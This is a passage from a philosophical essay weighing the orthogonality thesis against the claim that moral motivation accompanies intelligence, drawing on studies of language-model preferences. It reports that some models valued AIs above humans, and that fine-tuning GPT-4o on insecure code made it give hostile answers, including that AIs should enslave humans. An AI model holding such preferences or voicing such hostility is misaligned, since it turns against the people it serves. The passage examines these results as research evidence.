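Strictly speaking, the orthogonality thesis is compatible with all of this. As Dung says, Railton claims only that general intelligence may normally develop together with moral abilities, not that an immoral superintelligence is impossible. Dung's main reply is that a superintelligence could have moral ability without moral motivation, like the ethics professor who feels no inclination to follow her own advice.

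This reply doesn't fully answer Railton, because by sensitivity to ethical concerns he means the capacity to detect ethically relevant features and respond to them appropriately. A mind that knew exactly what its victim felt and carried on harming them would lack that capacity. The question is whether a mind has to give weight to other people's goals to learn well, or only has to understand them. Prediction seems to require only understanding. A good poker player, for example, models her opponents' hopes and fears in detail and uses what she learns to win their money.

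The argument about communities is stronger, but it applies only to minds that have to learn from one another. An AI trained on a society's written records benefits from centuries of honest inquiry without ever having been honest with anyone. Railton's hypothesis is therefore most plausible for creatures that grow up in a society, and gives us less reason to expect moral motivation in such an AI.

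### What language models show

AI systems of this last kind now exist, and researchers have tried to measure what they value. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied 23 language models, 18 open-source and five proprietary. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked each model which of two descriptions it would prefer, and reversed the order to check that position wasn't deciding the answer.

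They used these choices to calculate how much each model valued each outcome, assuming that this value varies around an average from one occasion to the next. If parrots have an average value of 2 and goldfish an average of 1, each with a variance of a half, the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. If such numbers predict a model's choices well, its preferences are coherent.

Larger models had more coherent preferences. One test of coherence is how often a model prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A. A model that chose at random would do this for a quarter of sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight patterns of choices are circular. In the largest models, the figure was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the preferences of different models became more alike as the models became more capable.

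This is only limited support for the view that intelligent minds converge, since coherence is no sign of moral insight. Gibbard's Caligula is perfectly coherent. Some of the models also valued AIs above human beings, and few people would regard that ranking as objectively true. Mazeika and colleagues could also change what a model valued. When they trained one to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, its political bias decreased, even in situations the training hadn't covered. The result fits Armstrong's view that designers can choose among many goals.

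Other experiments have changed a model's values by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and gets code with a hidden security flaw. When they then asked it eight selected questions on other subjects, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, and sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

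This finding lends some support to the idea that values come in bundles, because training the model in one kind of bad behaviour changed its answers on subjects unrelated to code. But it gives little reason to hope that good values come with intelligence, since the model's extensive knowledge of the world didn't prevent a small amount of extra training from making it much nastier.

The change also seems to depend on what the model was like beforehand. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage spreads widely but unevenly, so a model may answer some questions badly and others well. They could partly predict how a model would answer a question after the narrow training from its internal activity as it read that question before the training. They also looked for training schedules that would teach the narrow task equally well but leave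 the model with better values in general, and found no strong examples. One likely explanation for the spread is that the model has learned from human writing what sort of character would secretly sabotage someone's program, and begins to answer as that character would.

All these experiments are limited as evidence about possible minds because the models learned from human writing. The 23 models learned from much of the same text, and companies then trained many of them to be helpful and polite in similar ways. Their agreement is rather like agreement among 23 students who have read the same textbook. More capable students will agree more closely about what the book says, whether or not it is true. Suppose that models with this training had a 95% chance of agreeing if there are objective values and a 94% chance if there aren't. Seeing them agree should then raise someone's confidence that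 there are objective values from 50% to about 50.3%.

The same problem affects evidence on the other side. If narrow training can turn a language model against us, it may be because human writing contains many villains for the model to imitate. A mind that had never encountered a villain might respond differently, and we can't tell from these experiments whether its values would be easier or harder to change.

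A better test would need minds that had learned nothing from humans. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. It surpassed every human player without developing moral values, but it had never encountered anything except a board and stones. Researchers would have to let many minds develop general intelligence in separate simulated worlds, without human text, and then find out what each valued. The worlds would also have to differ greatly. If every world contained helpless young who died without care, the minds might all come to value looking after them, and this agreement would mainly reflect how the researchers had designed the worlds.
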